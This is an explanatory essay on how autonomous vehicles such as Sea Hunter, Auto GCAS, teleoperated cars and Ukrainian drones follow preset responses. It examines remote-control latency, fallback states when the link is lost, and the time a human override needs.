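Sea Hunter is a 132-foot trimaran that Leidos built for DARPA to follow quiet submarines for months without a crew. The usual danger on such a voyage is an ordinary ship in the way, and the preset response is to evade it under the international collision regulations (COLREGs).

When two vessels meet, these rules determine which has the right of way and how each should behave (Leidos, 2014). The "give-way" vessel must keep clear, and the "stand-on" vessel normally holds its course and speed. The software therefore has to identify a moving contact from radar returns, work out whether the vessels are meeting, crossing or overtaking, and apply the rule for that kind of encounter.

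Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues point out that the rules were written mainly for human operators, which left them open to interpretation and hard to quantify. For example, a give-way vessel must take "early and substantial action". An experienced captain has a feel for what that means, but software needs a distance or a time. Until people agree on a test of compliance, programmers have to interpret the law themselves. Woerner and colleagues propose a way to score a vessel's behaviour, based on court cases and experience at sea, that could serve as a "road test" for autonomous boats.

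Leidos tested its software on a small work boat before Sea Hunter was ready. Over 42 days at sea and 101 scenarios, the boat stayed more than a kilometre from the other vessel. Each scenario involved only one other vessel, and the company left crowded waters and deliberately hostile manoeuvres for later. Officers qualified to run a ship's deck wrote about 22,000 laboratory scenarios, according to U.S. Naval Institute's *Robot Ship Moves Through System Tests*, but these could include only situations the officers thought of. A trip along a busy 35-mile route in Mississippi was a better test in that respect, because nobody had scripted the traffic. The test boat, with observers aboard, avoided all of it.

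Sea Hunter could follow the rules only in certain well-defined situations when DARPA christened it in 2016. It couldn't recognise the lights, shapes and sounds that the rules prescribe, or tell one category of vessel from another, according to The Maritime Executive's *DARPA Christens (Mostly) Autonomous Vessel*. A power-driven vessel must normally keep out of the way of a boat that is fishing with nets, which shows special lights. Software that mistook such a boat for an ordinary motor vessel might hold its course when it should turn.

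The Maritime Executive's *Sea Hunter Sails to Hawaii Autonomously* (2019) reported that by early 2019 Sea Hunter had sailed from San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back with nobody aboard, except when people from an escort vessel briefly boarded to check its electrical and propulsion systems. On the way out, staff had to cross the swell in an inflatable boat to deal with a fault. A simple software fix cured it, according to Fortune, and the ten-day return was uneventful. The voyage tested endurance well, but an ocean crossing may involve very few close encounters with other ships.

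Sensors are still the weak point of autonomous vessels. *Fully Autonomous Surface Vessels*, a 2025 Ocean News article presenting Leidos's view, argues that the decision-making software has been good enough for years but is limited by the quality of its sensor data. Radar struggles with clutter and very close objects, especially in bad weather. Cameras fail in fog, heavy rain and high seas, and against low-contrast coastlines. Leidos has an interest in praising its own software, but the article says every company's boats share this weakness.

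In 2026, Sea Hunter took part in the RIMPAC naval exercise and travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously from Pearl Harbor to San Diego, according to Leidos (2026). Its sister ship Seahawk joined the USS Theodore Roosevelt's carrier strike group, which deployed on 14 October. SlashGear's *US Navy Deploys First Strike Group Equipped With A 'Large-Size' Drone Ship* describes this as the first deployment of a strike group with a large drone ship. Seahawk avoids other ships and also steers around restricted areas that people have marked in advance. Steering around marked areas is much easier to preset than avoiding ships, because the software doesn't have to recognise anything.

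In September 2026, Leidos reported a total of more than 200,000 nautical miles of autonomous operation. The Ocean News article had given more than 300,000 ten months earlier. The two figures may count different things. Neither shows how many times a vessel had to get out of another's way, which would be more useful to know.

### Evading the ground: Auto GCAS

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force attributes 26 per cent of its aircraft losses to such crashes, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Some pilots lose track of which way is up. Others pass out in a hard turn, when the acceleration drains blood from the brain. Those who pass out are unconscious for 12 seconds on average and need another 15 to recover, so a warning cannot help them.

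The automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, flies the aircraft out of danger itself. Its computer continually simulates the recovery it would fly if it took over now and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) describes the recovery as a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at five times the force of gravity and a climb. The computer takes control only when the simulated recovery no longer clears the ground with room to spare. It then flies the recovery and gives control back.

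The system also avoids false alarms by acting late. Ten seconds from a hillside, almost every pilot diving at it means to pull up, so intervening then would nearly always be unnecessary. In tests in 1998, pilots typically started their own pull-up with about 1.5 seconds to spare, according to *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a reporter's account of a demonstration flight. A pilot who still hasn't started to pull up after that is probably unconscious or disoriented. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS acts only after a human pilot would have. Most of the threats it responds to are therefore real. The patrol vehicle can't use this approach so easily, because waiting doesn't steadily make an intruder easier to recognise.

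Skoog's top three design priorities are, in order, to avoid harm, to let the pilot carry out the mission, and to prevent collisions. To avoid harm, the system should act only when it is reasonably certain not to make things worse. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing a nuisance warning above recovering the aircraft. Pilots can turn the system off, and may well do so after a few needless recoveries. The recoveries are also violent. On the demonstration flight, one threw a data cartridge through the cover of its case and into the canopy.

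*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists requirements that put these priorities into practice. The system must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. It must record every activation. The pilot must be able to choose the level of protection, interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

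*Ground Collision Avoidance System* reports that during development, pilots insisted on having the final say over their aircraft, so the test team at first let them override the automatic recovery at any time. The team then found that 0.3 seconds of pilot input in the wrong direction could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. They changed the design so that during a recovery the pilot couldn't roll or yaw the aircraft but could pull up harder within limits. To stop the recovery, the pilot had to press a paddle switch on the stick or push with 19 pounds of force.

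The system can therefore override the pilot's stick inputs unless the pilot deliberately presses a switch to cancel the recovery. This seems a good arrangement for disorientation, because a confused pull on the stick has no effect but an alert pilot can still cancel a mistaken recovery. It works less well if a disoriented pilot is convinced that the recovery is a malfunction and presses the switch.

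The 1998 team flew 29 flights and more than 350 test manoeuvres. In one demonstration, the pilot pretended to have passed out and let the aircraft fall until it was descending at about 900 feet per second. At that rate, a pilot unconscious for 12 seconds would lose nearly 11,000 feet. The system recovered the aircraft 280 feet above an artificial floor that the team had set high for safety. On the same flight, the pilot flew over hills and power lines at about 200 feet and more than 500 knots, and the system made no needless recoveries.

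By 2022 the Air Force credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s. No one can confirm that those aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but it is very likely, since they were diving at the ground with seconds left. The count excludes any crashes the system failed to prevent. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that engineers have continued to adjust the system since tests in 2010, widening its protection and reducing needless activations.

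The US Navy has been slower to adopt Auto GCAS. Its Super Hornet fighters have a system that detects an impending collision with the ground but only warns the pilot. In its 2026 budget request, the Navy said Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal accidents over the previous two decades. By September 2026, it was preparing to install Auto GCAS on Super Hornets and their electronic-warfare variant, the Growler, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

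Researchers are also testing control barrier functions, a mathematical method that can adjust a command just enough to keep an aircraft inside a defined safe region. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes work with this method on an experimental F-16. It could correct the pilot a little at a time instead of taking over at the last moment. However, as with blended control, the pilot might not notice a small correction.

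### Is a preset response a human decision?

Nobody at the fence chooses to play the warning, and an unconscious pilot doesn't choose to pull up. One defence of such responses is that a human being did decide on them, only earlier. The argument goes like this:

1. A person chose the rule.
2. That person foresaw the situation in which the vehicle would apply it.
3. That person accepted the result.
4. So the response is that person's decision, even though the vehicle carries it out later.

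Auto GCAS fits the argument well. Engineers wrote the rule, and by Skoog's count more than 40 evaluation pilots had taken part in about 2,500 automatic recoveries by 2009. The rule depends on one measurable condition, whether the aircraft still has room to recover. The pilot who will feel the pull-up can also choose the protection level beforehand or switch the system off.

The patrol vehicle is a harder case. Suppose a man with a gunshot wound staggers towards it for help. When he comes within 15 metres, the preset rule makes the vehicle back away, leaving him on the track. The officer approved that rule with attackers in mind and did not consider wounded men.

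The officer who approved withdrawing from everyone who approached the vehicle took a risk with a crude rule, but did not decide to abandon a wounded man. Anyone who approves a rule without exceptions accepts that it will sometimes go wrong. A defender could reply that the officer did decide this case, because the officer knew people would approach and nobody foresees every detail of what they decide. But the officer foresaw this case only if it is described vaguely, as "a person approaching". That description leaves out that the man was wounded and asking for help, which should have changed the response.

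Maritime collision regulations have long allowed a captain to depart from them when necessary to avoid immediate danger, which leaves part of the decision to whoever is there. The patrol vehicle's closest equivalent is its "wait for operator" state. The officer could set the vehicle to stop and call the operator when someone approaches, and accept that an attacker will occasionally damage it.

Misclassification causes a different problem. Suppose the officer approves the rule "withdraw from anyone with a rifle". The vehicle actually withdraws whenever its software reports a rifle, so it also retreats from the farm worker's hoe. Even with identical software, whether the officer chose such needless retreats depends on what the officer knew when approving the rule. An officer who had seen the calculation above and knew that about 20 of every 22 alarms would be false accepted them. If the contractor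 had mentioned only the 95 per cent detection rate, the officer did not knowingly accept them.

A mistaken classification can be harmless when someone is able to step in. In December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and its emergency Autoland system took over, chose an airport and landed there. It was the system's first use in a real emergency, according to SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*. Its automatic message to air traffic control reported an incapacitated crew, but both pilots were conscious and had put on oxygen masks, according to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg's *Автопилот за пръв път приземи самолет без човешка намеса*. They let the system continue and stood ready to take over, so the landing was partly their decision.

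The pilots were also the people at risk, but the officer at the border accepts false alarms on behalf of farm workers, who had no say. That is tolerable when the response is a bright light and a recording, but much harder to defend as the response becomes more dangerous, even if the officer has studied the error rates carefully.

The argument is weakest for a learned classifier, because the officer chose to use it but nobody chose the rule it applies. Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, so an engineer can trace any activation to a predicted path, a terrain map and a margin that somebody chose. When a classifier learns from thousands of pictures, nobody writes down what makes a shape count as a person. It may rely on finding something warm and upright against cold ground, which would work in the training pictures but fail on a hot night or when someone is crawling.

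Testing can show an officer when to trust a classifier, even if nobody knows exactly what it responds to, and measured error rates give the officer a definite risk to accept. Armies have long relied on guard dogs in the same way, training and testing them without knowing exactly what they could smell. But the error rates are a good guide only in conditions that resemble the tests, and an intruder has every reason to look for conditions that nobody tested.

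Engineers can also constrain the learned component with hand-written rules. In run-time assurance, a simple monitor checks a complex controller and intervenes when the vehicle is about to break a safety limit. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations* calls this the most likely near-term way to certify advanced control systems, until engineers can prove how neural networks will behave. It suits collision avoidance because a rule like "stay above this height" is easy to specify and check. It is much less useful for the patrol vehicle. A monitor could stop the vehicle from leaving the track or driving too fast, but it would need another classifier to recognise farm workers before it could enforce "never treat a farm worker as an intruder".

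## Remote control and loss of the link

When the patrol vehicle meets a case that its rules don't cover, the best it can do is stop and wait for the operator. Stopping helps only if the operator can see what is happening and send a command in time. Both depend on a link that always adds some delay and sometimes fails.

### The control loop

Remote driving works as a loop. A camera on the vehicle takes a picture, a computer compresses it, and the link carries it to a screen in the control room. The operator watches the screen and turns a steering wheel. The link carries this movement back as a command, and motors on the vehicle steer its road wheels. The next picture shows the operator the result.

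Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured the delays in remotely driving a test car in Luxembourg. They put motion sensors on the car's steering wheel and the operator's, a light in front of the car's camera, and a light detector on the operator's screen. Over a commercial 5G network, the picture typically took 190 milliseconds to reach the screen, and the car's steering wheel began to turn 311 milliseconds after the operator's. Together, these delays came to about half a second. On 4G, the total was only about 20 milliseconds longer.

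The table breaks down the delay on 5G. The researchers estimated the camera and steering figures by subtracting everything they could measure from the totals.

| Part of the loop | Average delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Camera | 120 |
| Preparing the picture for sending | 39 |
| Network, from car to operator | 15 |
| Decoding and displaying the picture | 19 |
| Reading the operator's wheel and processing the command | 25 |
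| Network, from operator to car | 10 |
| Turning the car's wheels | 270 |

The network accounts for only about 25 milliseconds of the 500-millisecond delay, so a faster camera and quicker steering motors would help this car more than a better network. But the car was parked during the test, and a moving vehicle's connection may be much worse in some places than in others.

The patrol vehicle travels 5 metres in half a second at its usual speed of 10 metres per second. At 80 km/h, the higher of the two published speeds for Guardium, a vehicle would travel about 11 metres. If the operator's screen shows a concrete block 20 metres ahead of the patrol vehicle, the block is really about 18 metres away, because the picture is already 0.19 seconds old. Even if the operator turns the wheel instantly, the vehicle will be only 15 metres from the block by the time it responds, and a real operator's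 reaction time will reduce that distance further.

It is unclear how much delay a remote driver can tolerate. Provost and colleagues cite one recommended maximum of 170 milliseconds. They also cite a finding that performance starts to suffer at 100 milliseconds and becomes unacceptable after 500, but this comes from a study of multiplayer computer games. Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025), in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, measured a picture delay of 202 milliseconds and judged their system safe for remote driving below 20 km/h. They based this judgement on the picture delay alone, and in the later Luxembourg test some of the same researchers found that the steering delay was even longer.

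Small increases in delay can greatly impair remote driving. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, ran 180 simulated drives at 30 km/h in which software replaced the remote operator and steered by the delayed video. The car finished every route with a video delay of 150 milliseconds but fewer than half at 225 milliseconds, although it travels only about 60 centimetres in the extra time. The software was correcting for where the car had been, so it steered too far one way and then too far the other. Delaying its commands as well made the car fail sooner.

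People can learn to anticipate a delay, but they also add a delay of their own, so a human driver might do better or worse than this software. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about optimistic claims. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reports a picture delay of 150 to 160 milliseconds, plus a 5G network delay of 18 to 20 milliseconds, and describes this as optimal for remote driving. The total is within the range where Khalil and Kwon's simulated car began to leave the road.

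### What the operator can see

Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry each second, affects delay as well as picture quality, because a bigger picture takes longer to send. In the Luxembourg test, the average compressed picture was 20.8 kilobits and the video link carried 1,376 kilobits per second, so each picture took about 15 milliseconds to send. The largest pictures, at 50 kilobits, would have taken about 36 milliseconds. Adding a rear camera and two side cameras of the same quality would quadruple the data, so sending all four pictures over the same link would take about 60 milliseconds. A designer with limited bandwidth therefore has to balance a wide field of view against sharp pictures and short delays.

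An onboard driver can look over a shoulder, feel the vehicle tilt and hear a wheel scrape against a rock, but a remote operator has only what the sensors pick up and the link delivers. *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) describes attempts to make up for some of this lost information by combining data from several sensors into a view from above.

Tener and Lanir (2025), in *Guiding, not Driving*, showed a mock-up of a similar view to 14 specialists in remotely operated ground vehicles, and all of them found it helpful. One warned that real sensors couldn't produce it, because laser scanners have a limited range and objects block their beams. The same participant said that when a business unit built something like it, the users stopped looking at the camera pictures altogether. This is worrying because a child hidden from the sensors by a parked van would not appear in the view from above,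 and the space would look safe.

### Remote driving and remote assistance

In remote driving, the operator steers, accelerates and brakes continuously. In remote assistance, the operator gives the vehicle a point to head for, a path to follow or permission to do something, and the vehicle carries out the instruction, controlling its own speed and braking for obstacles.

Delay does much less harm in remote assistance than in remote driving. A steering correction that arrives half a second late may be wrong, but if the patrol vehicle has stopped in front of an obstacle, an instruction to pass the obstacle on the left is just as useful half a second later. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that a person could safely take over driving remotely only below about 10 miles per hour (16 km/h) or after the vehicle had pulled over. The experiment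 therefore excluded remote driving and compared three forms of assistance.

The 23 participants were 24 years old on average and had no experience of remote control. Each guided simulated cars through motorway roadworks. One to four cars needed help at once, and the participant had two minutes to get them all through. With one interface, participants chose from paths the car generated. With another, they clicked a series of points for the car to follow. With the third, they drew the path by dragging the mouse.

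| Interface | Fewest inputs needed per car | Usability (out of 100, higher is better) | Workload (out of 20, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a suggested path | 3 | 82 | 6.1 |
| Clicking points | 7 | 65 | 8.0 |
| Drawing a path | 10 | 58 | 9.7 |

The minimum inputs apply only if the operator doesn't zoom out. Participants also missed the fewest requests when they chose from suggested paths, and drawing did worst by comparison when four cars needed help. Satisfaction with suggested paths was lower according to the paper's abstract, but higher according to its detailed results.

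The experiment's conditions favored the winning method because there was no delay and the car could always suggest at least one good path. A real car may need help precisely because it can't find one. Colley and colleagues recommend letting operators click points in that case, which seems sensible because somebody else then has to work out a path.

Tener and Lanir tested a different kind of assistance, in which the operator selects commands such as "Bypass from Left" on a touchscreen. Five of their participants had operated or commanded army vehicles built on the Tomcar, the buggy also used for Guardium. They worked through three scenes: police blocking a road, a busy junction, and an obstacle.

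Thirteen of the 14 participants thought that guiding a vehicle by such commands was realistic and desirable. But four preferred a steering wheel and pedals for the busy junction, and one explained that a motorcycle might appear and force a sudden swerve. Another participant estimated that commands would be enough in seven cases out of ten. The study is good evidence of what experienced operators want, but its prototype consisted of 175 still screens, so it couldn't show whether commands are faster or safer than driving. Tener and Lanir are unsure how much time commands save, because the operator still has to watch the vehicle carry them out.

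One of the commands was "Progress Slowly", and a participant asked whether the vehicle would creep forward and stop or travel a fixed distance. A designer has to settle this in advance, so the designer makes part of the decision even when an operator gives the order.

### Overruling the vehicle's safety limits

A vehicle that drives itself between instructions may reject an instruction. Tener and Lanir would let the operator overrule it when the obstacle is a "logical constraint", such as when the vehicle rejects crossing a solid line to get round an animal blocking the lane, or has misidentified a shadow as an object. They would not allow this for a physical obstacle, such as a wall or a deep puddle.

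This rule works well when the kind of obstacle is known, but a vehicle that stops for a shadow does so because it can't tell the shadow from a solid object. If its software treats every uncertain shape as a physical obstacle, the operator can't overrule it in the cases where human judgement would help most. If the operator can always overrule it, the vehicle will drive into whatever the operator misjudges, such as a puddle whose depth is hard to judge on a screen.

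A compromise would be to let the operator reclassify the obstacle but limit the vehicle to walking pace until it has passed the obstacle. At 1 metre per second, the vehicle would travel only 50 centimetres during the half-second delay, and a bumper that stops it on contact would limit the damage if the "shadow" turned out to be a rock. This wouldn't help with the puddle, for which the vehicle would need a depth sensor or the operator would have to find another route.

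### When the link fails

A lost link is a loss of the communications that a remote operator needs to watch or command the vehicle. The vehicle usually detects it when signals stop arriving. Since it can't distinguish a short interruption from a long one at the start, a designer has to decide how long signals can be absent before the vehicle treats the link as lost. With a limit of one second, a remotely driven patrol vehicle would travel 10 metres with nobody steering before it reacted. A much shorter limit would make it stop at every brief interruption.

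After that, it needs a preset response. The main options are below.

| Response | When it works well | What can go wrong | What someone must choose beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with the last command | Short interruptions in open sea or sky | The last command was a turn | How long to continue |
| Hold position or circle | The link is likely to come back | Fuel runs out | Where to hold, and what to do when fuel is low |
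| Return | The way back is clear | Something has blocked the way since | The route and destination |
| Land | A light drone over empty ground | It comes down on people or in enemy hands | Acceptable landing places |
| Stop | A ground vehicle on a quiet track | It blocks a road | Where it must not stop |
| Carry on with the mission | The task needs no further decisions | Nobody can call it off | Which tasks may continue |

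Once the link is gone, the operator has no say in how the vehicle responds. The vehicle follows the decisions in the last column, which people may have written and approved months earlier. This is true even of "continue", which looks like obedience to the operator. For example, the operator may have ordered a left turn for the next second or two, but a programmer decided that the vehicle would keep turning for ten.

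Suppose the operator drives the patrol vehicle off its track to look at a gap in the fence, and the link fails while the vehicle is crossing a farm lane. The vehicle follows its preset response and stops, blocking the only road to the farm. The officer who approved that response was thinking of the patrol track, where a stopped vehicle is in nobody's way. A better rule would take the vehicle's position into account, but the officer would have had to think of the lane beforehand.

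When a robotaxi's software can't continue safely, the vehicle normally slows down, pulls over if it can, and stops, but a stopped vehicle can cause trouble too. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In 2023 around ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked its narrow streets. In 2026 one stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, and obstructed an ambulance crew until emergency workers steered it out of the way by hand. The paper doesn't attribute these stops to lost links, but a car that stopped for that reason would block a street just as much.

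In Austin, the emergency workers could move the car because they could reach its steering wheel. A driver's seat lets a person on the spot recover the vehicle without any link, provided that the software allows it.

### Fallback states for ships

The International Maritime Organization's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* is the fullest official treatment of these questions. The organisation, the United Nations body for shipping, invited governments to apply the code from 1 July 2026, though it is voluntary for now. The code applies to cargo ships and excludes warships, so it doesn't cover vessels like Sea Hunter when a navy operates them.

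The code starts from a ship's "operational envelope", a description of what the ship can do and under what conditions, including the weather, the area and the quality of its connection to shore. It then distinguishes several degrees of trouble:

- In a degraded state, something has gone wrong but the ship as a whole is still within its envelope. A ship that has lost one of two satellite links might be an example.
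- A fallback state is a predefined state that the ship enters when it can't stay within its envelope.
- If even the fallback state fails to contain the problem, the crew or operators turn to a contingency plan.

Designers have to plan how the ship will enter the fallback state, stay in it safely and leave it, and they must be able to test all this. The response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea. The ship should be able to alert its crew and remote operators that it is entering a fallback state. Depending on the risks, it may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time, because a single fault could disable both the engines and the only planned response.

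The code calls for enough spare equipment to keep the link at full capacity after any single failure. Operators should monitor the link's performance against stated requirements and have measures ready in case it worsens, including a fallback state if necessary. When capacity drops, the most important data should go first, in an order set in advance. The ship's engines and electrical systems must withstand loss of the link, and its anchor must work remotely or automatically in a fallback state.

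The code does not specify whether a ship that loses its link should anchor, hold its position or head for a port. The company that wants to operate the ship proposes the responses, and the government that certifies it has to approve them. Its certificate comes with a record that lists the conditions for entering each fallback state, the response, and the order of priority if there are several. This is useful after an accident, because it shows what people decided beforehand. The patrol vehicle's version might look like this:

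| Condition of entry | Predefined response |
|---|---|
| One second of silence while the operator is driving | Brake to a stop and switch on the hazard lamps |
| Two minutes of silence on the patrol track | Return to the gate at walking pace |
| Two minutes of silence anywhere else | Stay put until a soldier arrives |
| Signs of an intruder in the control room's systems | Stop, and ignore the control room until a soldier aboard restores the connection |

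In the last condition, unlike the others, the link may be working perfectly. If attackers take over the control centre, the vehicle keeps receiving commands, so a rule triggered by loss of signal will never apply. The code therefore requires a way to detect a breach early and a separate mechanism to cut off the centre's communications and control. Then either the ship enters a fallback state until it has a secure connection to a secure centre, or control passes to another location, which can be the ship itself. The compromised centre should stay disconnected until its security has been restored and checked.

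The code doesn't settle who should be able to disconnect the centre. If only the centre's staff can do it, attackers may prevent them. If the ship's software can do it, a false alarm could lock out the legitimate operators while the ship is in a busy strait. Giving the power to a second centre avoids both problems but creates another target. For a vehicle with people aboard, the simplest answer is probably a switch they can reach.

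### Jamming in Ukraine

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with interference. Both armies in Ukraine heavily jam each other's drones, so the war is probably the hardest test so far of remote control and of the rules a vehicle follows when it loses the link.

According to The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, a jammed drone does whatever its programming prescribes. Some Russian drones fly on, while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. One Ukrainian unit exploits the second response by jamming a drone until it turns back, stopping until it comes forward again, and repeating this until the drone runs out of fuel. The unit can do this without access to the drone's controls, because jamming triggers a rule that a programmer presumably wrote to save drones.

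The same unit sends drones false commands while posing as their operator. A drone that accepts these commands gets no indication that its link is lost, just as when a control centre is compromised.

A drone that keeps flying after losing its link still needs to know its position, so Ukraine also jams satellite navigation. An adviser to Ukraine's president estimated that jamming diverted about 40 per cent of the Russian drones that attacked Kyiv in early autumn 2026 (Dima, 2026, *Ucraina și Rusia, cursă tehnologică în războiul electronic*). Russia responded by having operators steer drones to their targets by radio in real time, which helped the drones hit bridges and depots in October. Ukraine then built a system to jam those radio signals too. When it works, the drones can lose their way and keep flying over Kyiv and the surrounding area instead of crashing, which protects the target but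 may endanger other people.

Ukrainian officers claim that Lima, a Ukrainian jamming system, can neutralise 70 to 95 per cent of radio-controlled drones in its area, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine seeks response to new Russian air offensive*. These figures may well be too high because they come from the people who make and use the system. Russia has also mounted jammers on some of its attack drones to cut the links of Ukrainian interceptor drones, although the early results look mixed, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*.

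The small first-person-view (FPV) drones at the front depend even more on the link, because the pilot steers by live video. Schwennesen, in *Eyewitness to war*, argues that jamming of the control signal has not disabled Ukraine's small-drone fleet, partly because the signal hops between frequencies. He considers the video signal much more vulnerable. Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) expected Russia to keep using many radio-controlled ones.

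Onboard guidance now does some of what the link used to do. Many Ukrainian drones have a "target lock", according to HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The operator marks a target on the video, and the drone can then follow it for the last few seconds without a signal. This also helps when nobody is jamming, since a steep dive can break a drone's satellite connection. According to the newsletter Trench Art, the wide adoption of such guidance has largely solved a problem that had left one foreign volunteer disillusioned with FPV drones.

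Calling the jamming problem "largely solved" seems too strong, because a target lock works only after the operator has found a target. A jammer that cuts the video before then can still prevent the attack. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes other systems that replace satellite navigation by comparing camera pictures with stored maps or by recognising landmarks. These systems can get a drone to the right area without a signal, but they don't choose its target. In March 2026, KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* still described military AI in Ukraine as mainly keeping a human in the loop. Onboard guidance has replaced the link most fully at the end of the flight, when the operator would otherwise have a last chance to call off the attack.

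These accounts are all about aircraft and missiles. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* also covers the uncrewed land and sea vehicles that Ukraine uses widely, but it is less clear how far the lessons apply to them. A boat or ground vehicle can at least stop when it loses its link. But a target lock is little use to a supply vehicle that has to find its way around craters for several kilometres. Its aerial is also close to the ground, so hills and buildings can block the signal even without jamming.

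The patrol vehicle could easily end up like the drone that flew back and forth until its fuel ran out. If it returns to the gate after two minutes without a signal, anyone with a jammer can send it away from the fence. If it stops instead, they can choose where it stops. Continuing the patrol would be harder to exploit, though the operator couldn't call off the patrol while the jamming lasted. Continuing is probably the best choice for an unarmed vehicle that brakes for obstacles and carries only lamps and a loudspeaker.

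## Human override and the time it needs

A working link lets the operator correct the vehicle only if the operator notices the mistake and acts in time. Equipment such as a stop button or joystick is usually the easiest part of override to get right, although designers often treat it as the whole of override.

### What counts as an override

Overriding means taking over a function that another person or software is performing, as when the patrol vehicle's operator takes the wheel. People often use the word for other kinds of intervention, which differ in when the person acts and what happens if the person does nothing.

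| Intervention | When the person acts | If the person does nothing | Example from the patrol vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Before the action | The vehicle waits | The operator permits a detour |
| Veto | After the software announces an action but before it starts | The action goes ahead | The operator cancels a detour |
| Abort | During the action | The action runs to its end | The operator cuts off a recorded warning |
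| Override | While the software performs a function | The software keeps performing it | The operator takes the wheel |
| Shut down | At any time | The system keeps running | The operator cuts the power |

An override usually demands more of the operator than a veto. To veto a detour, the operator only has to know that it is a bad idea, but to take the wheel, the operator also has to know where to steer. Pressing a stop button is an unusually easy override because the operator takes over the vehicle's speed and has only one choice, which is to stop. Shutting down is also easy, but it leaves nobody doing the job, which is tolerable for a vehicle on a quiet track but disastrous for a helicopter.

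One weapon can offer several forms of human override. Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on such systems as an Army psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it. The operator can still abort a missile in flight.

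Requiring human approval can be close to worthless as a form of control, even though it looks like the strictest form because nothing happens without it. Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American argument from international talks on autonomous weapons that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the machine's recommendations exercises little judgment, if any.

### Four conditions

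An operator can override successfully only if four things are true at once:

- The operator knows that something is wrong.
- The operator has the authority to step in.
- The operator has a working means of doing so that doesn't depend on the system that is failing.
- There is enough time.

Recognizing that an override is needed is often the hardest part. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers remotely operated ships, distinguishes two kinds of operator. A backup operator follows the navigational information and decides whether to take over, while a standby operator waits until the system asks for help. In three of the review's four scenarios, the ship's own system detects the problem. In the fourth, detection depends on the operator, and a standby operator would probably miss the problem.

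Authority can fail through ordinary delays. If the patrol vehicle's operator needs the shift commander's permission to stop a patrol, the operator must wait for the commander to answer the phone.

Whether an override is independent of the vehicle's driving computer depends on how it is wired. If the computer freezes with the accelerator on, a stop button that only sends it a message will do nothing. A separate circuit that cuts the motor and applies the brakes would still work, as long as the link carries the stop signal.

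Testing that the override button works checks only one of the four conditions for a successful override. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the operator could override successfully only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

### The time test

The time condition can be written as a sum. An override works only if:

alert + link delay + regaining awareness + decision + command + actuation < time before action is too late

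Suppose a man collapses on the track 120 metres ahead of the patrol vehicle. The software classifies him as dry grass that the vehicle can drive over. Because the classification is uncertain, the software alerts the operator, but the vehicle continues at 10 metres per second. It needs 10 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 110 metres, or 11 seconds, to avoid hitting him.

The link and actuation figures below are close to the delays measured on the remotely driven test car in Luxembourg. The others are invented.

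| Step | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The software registers its doubt and sends an alert | 1.0 |
| Link delay | The picture reaches the control room | 0.2 |
| Regaining awareness | The operator finds the right screen and works out what is on the track | 5.0 |
| Decision | The operator decides to stop the vehicle | 2.5 |
| Command | The operator reaches for the stop button and presses it | 1.0 |
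| Actuation | The command reaches the vehicle and the brakes start to work | 0.3 |
| Total | | 10.0 |

The override works with one second to spare, and the vehicle stops 10 metres short of the man.

If the operator is helping another vehicle when the alert arrives and takes five seconds to turn away from that task, the total rises to 15 seconds. The vehicle reaches the man after 12, so it hits him three seconds before the stop command takes effect, even though the operator did everything correctly and the button worked.

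The operator spends half of the original ten seconds regaining awareness. A screen that immediately showed the operator the right picture might save several seconds, whereas a perfect network would save a few tenths of a second at most.

The designers can also give the operator more time by slowing the vehicle. If it patrolled at 7.6 metres per second instead of 10, its braking distance would fall to about 6 metres and the operator would have 15 seconds, just enough to cover the wait. A better option would be for the vehicle to slow to 5 metres per second whenever it sent an alert. The operator would then have 22 seconds in all, and the vehicle would lose very little time on the many false alerts caused by grass.

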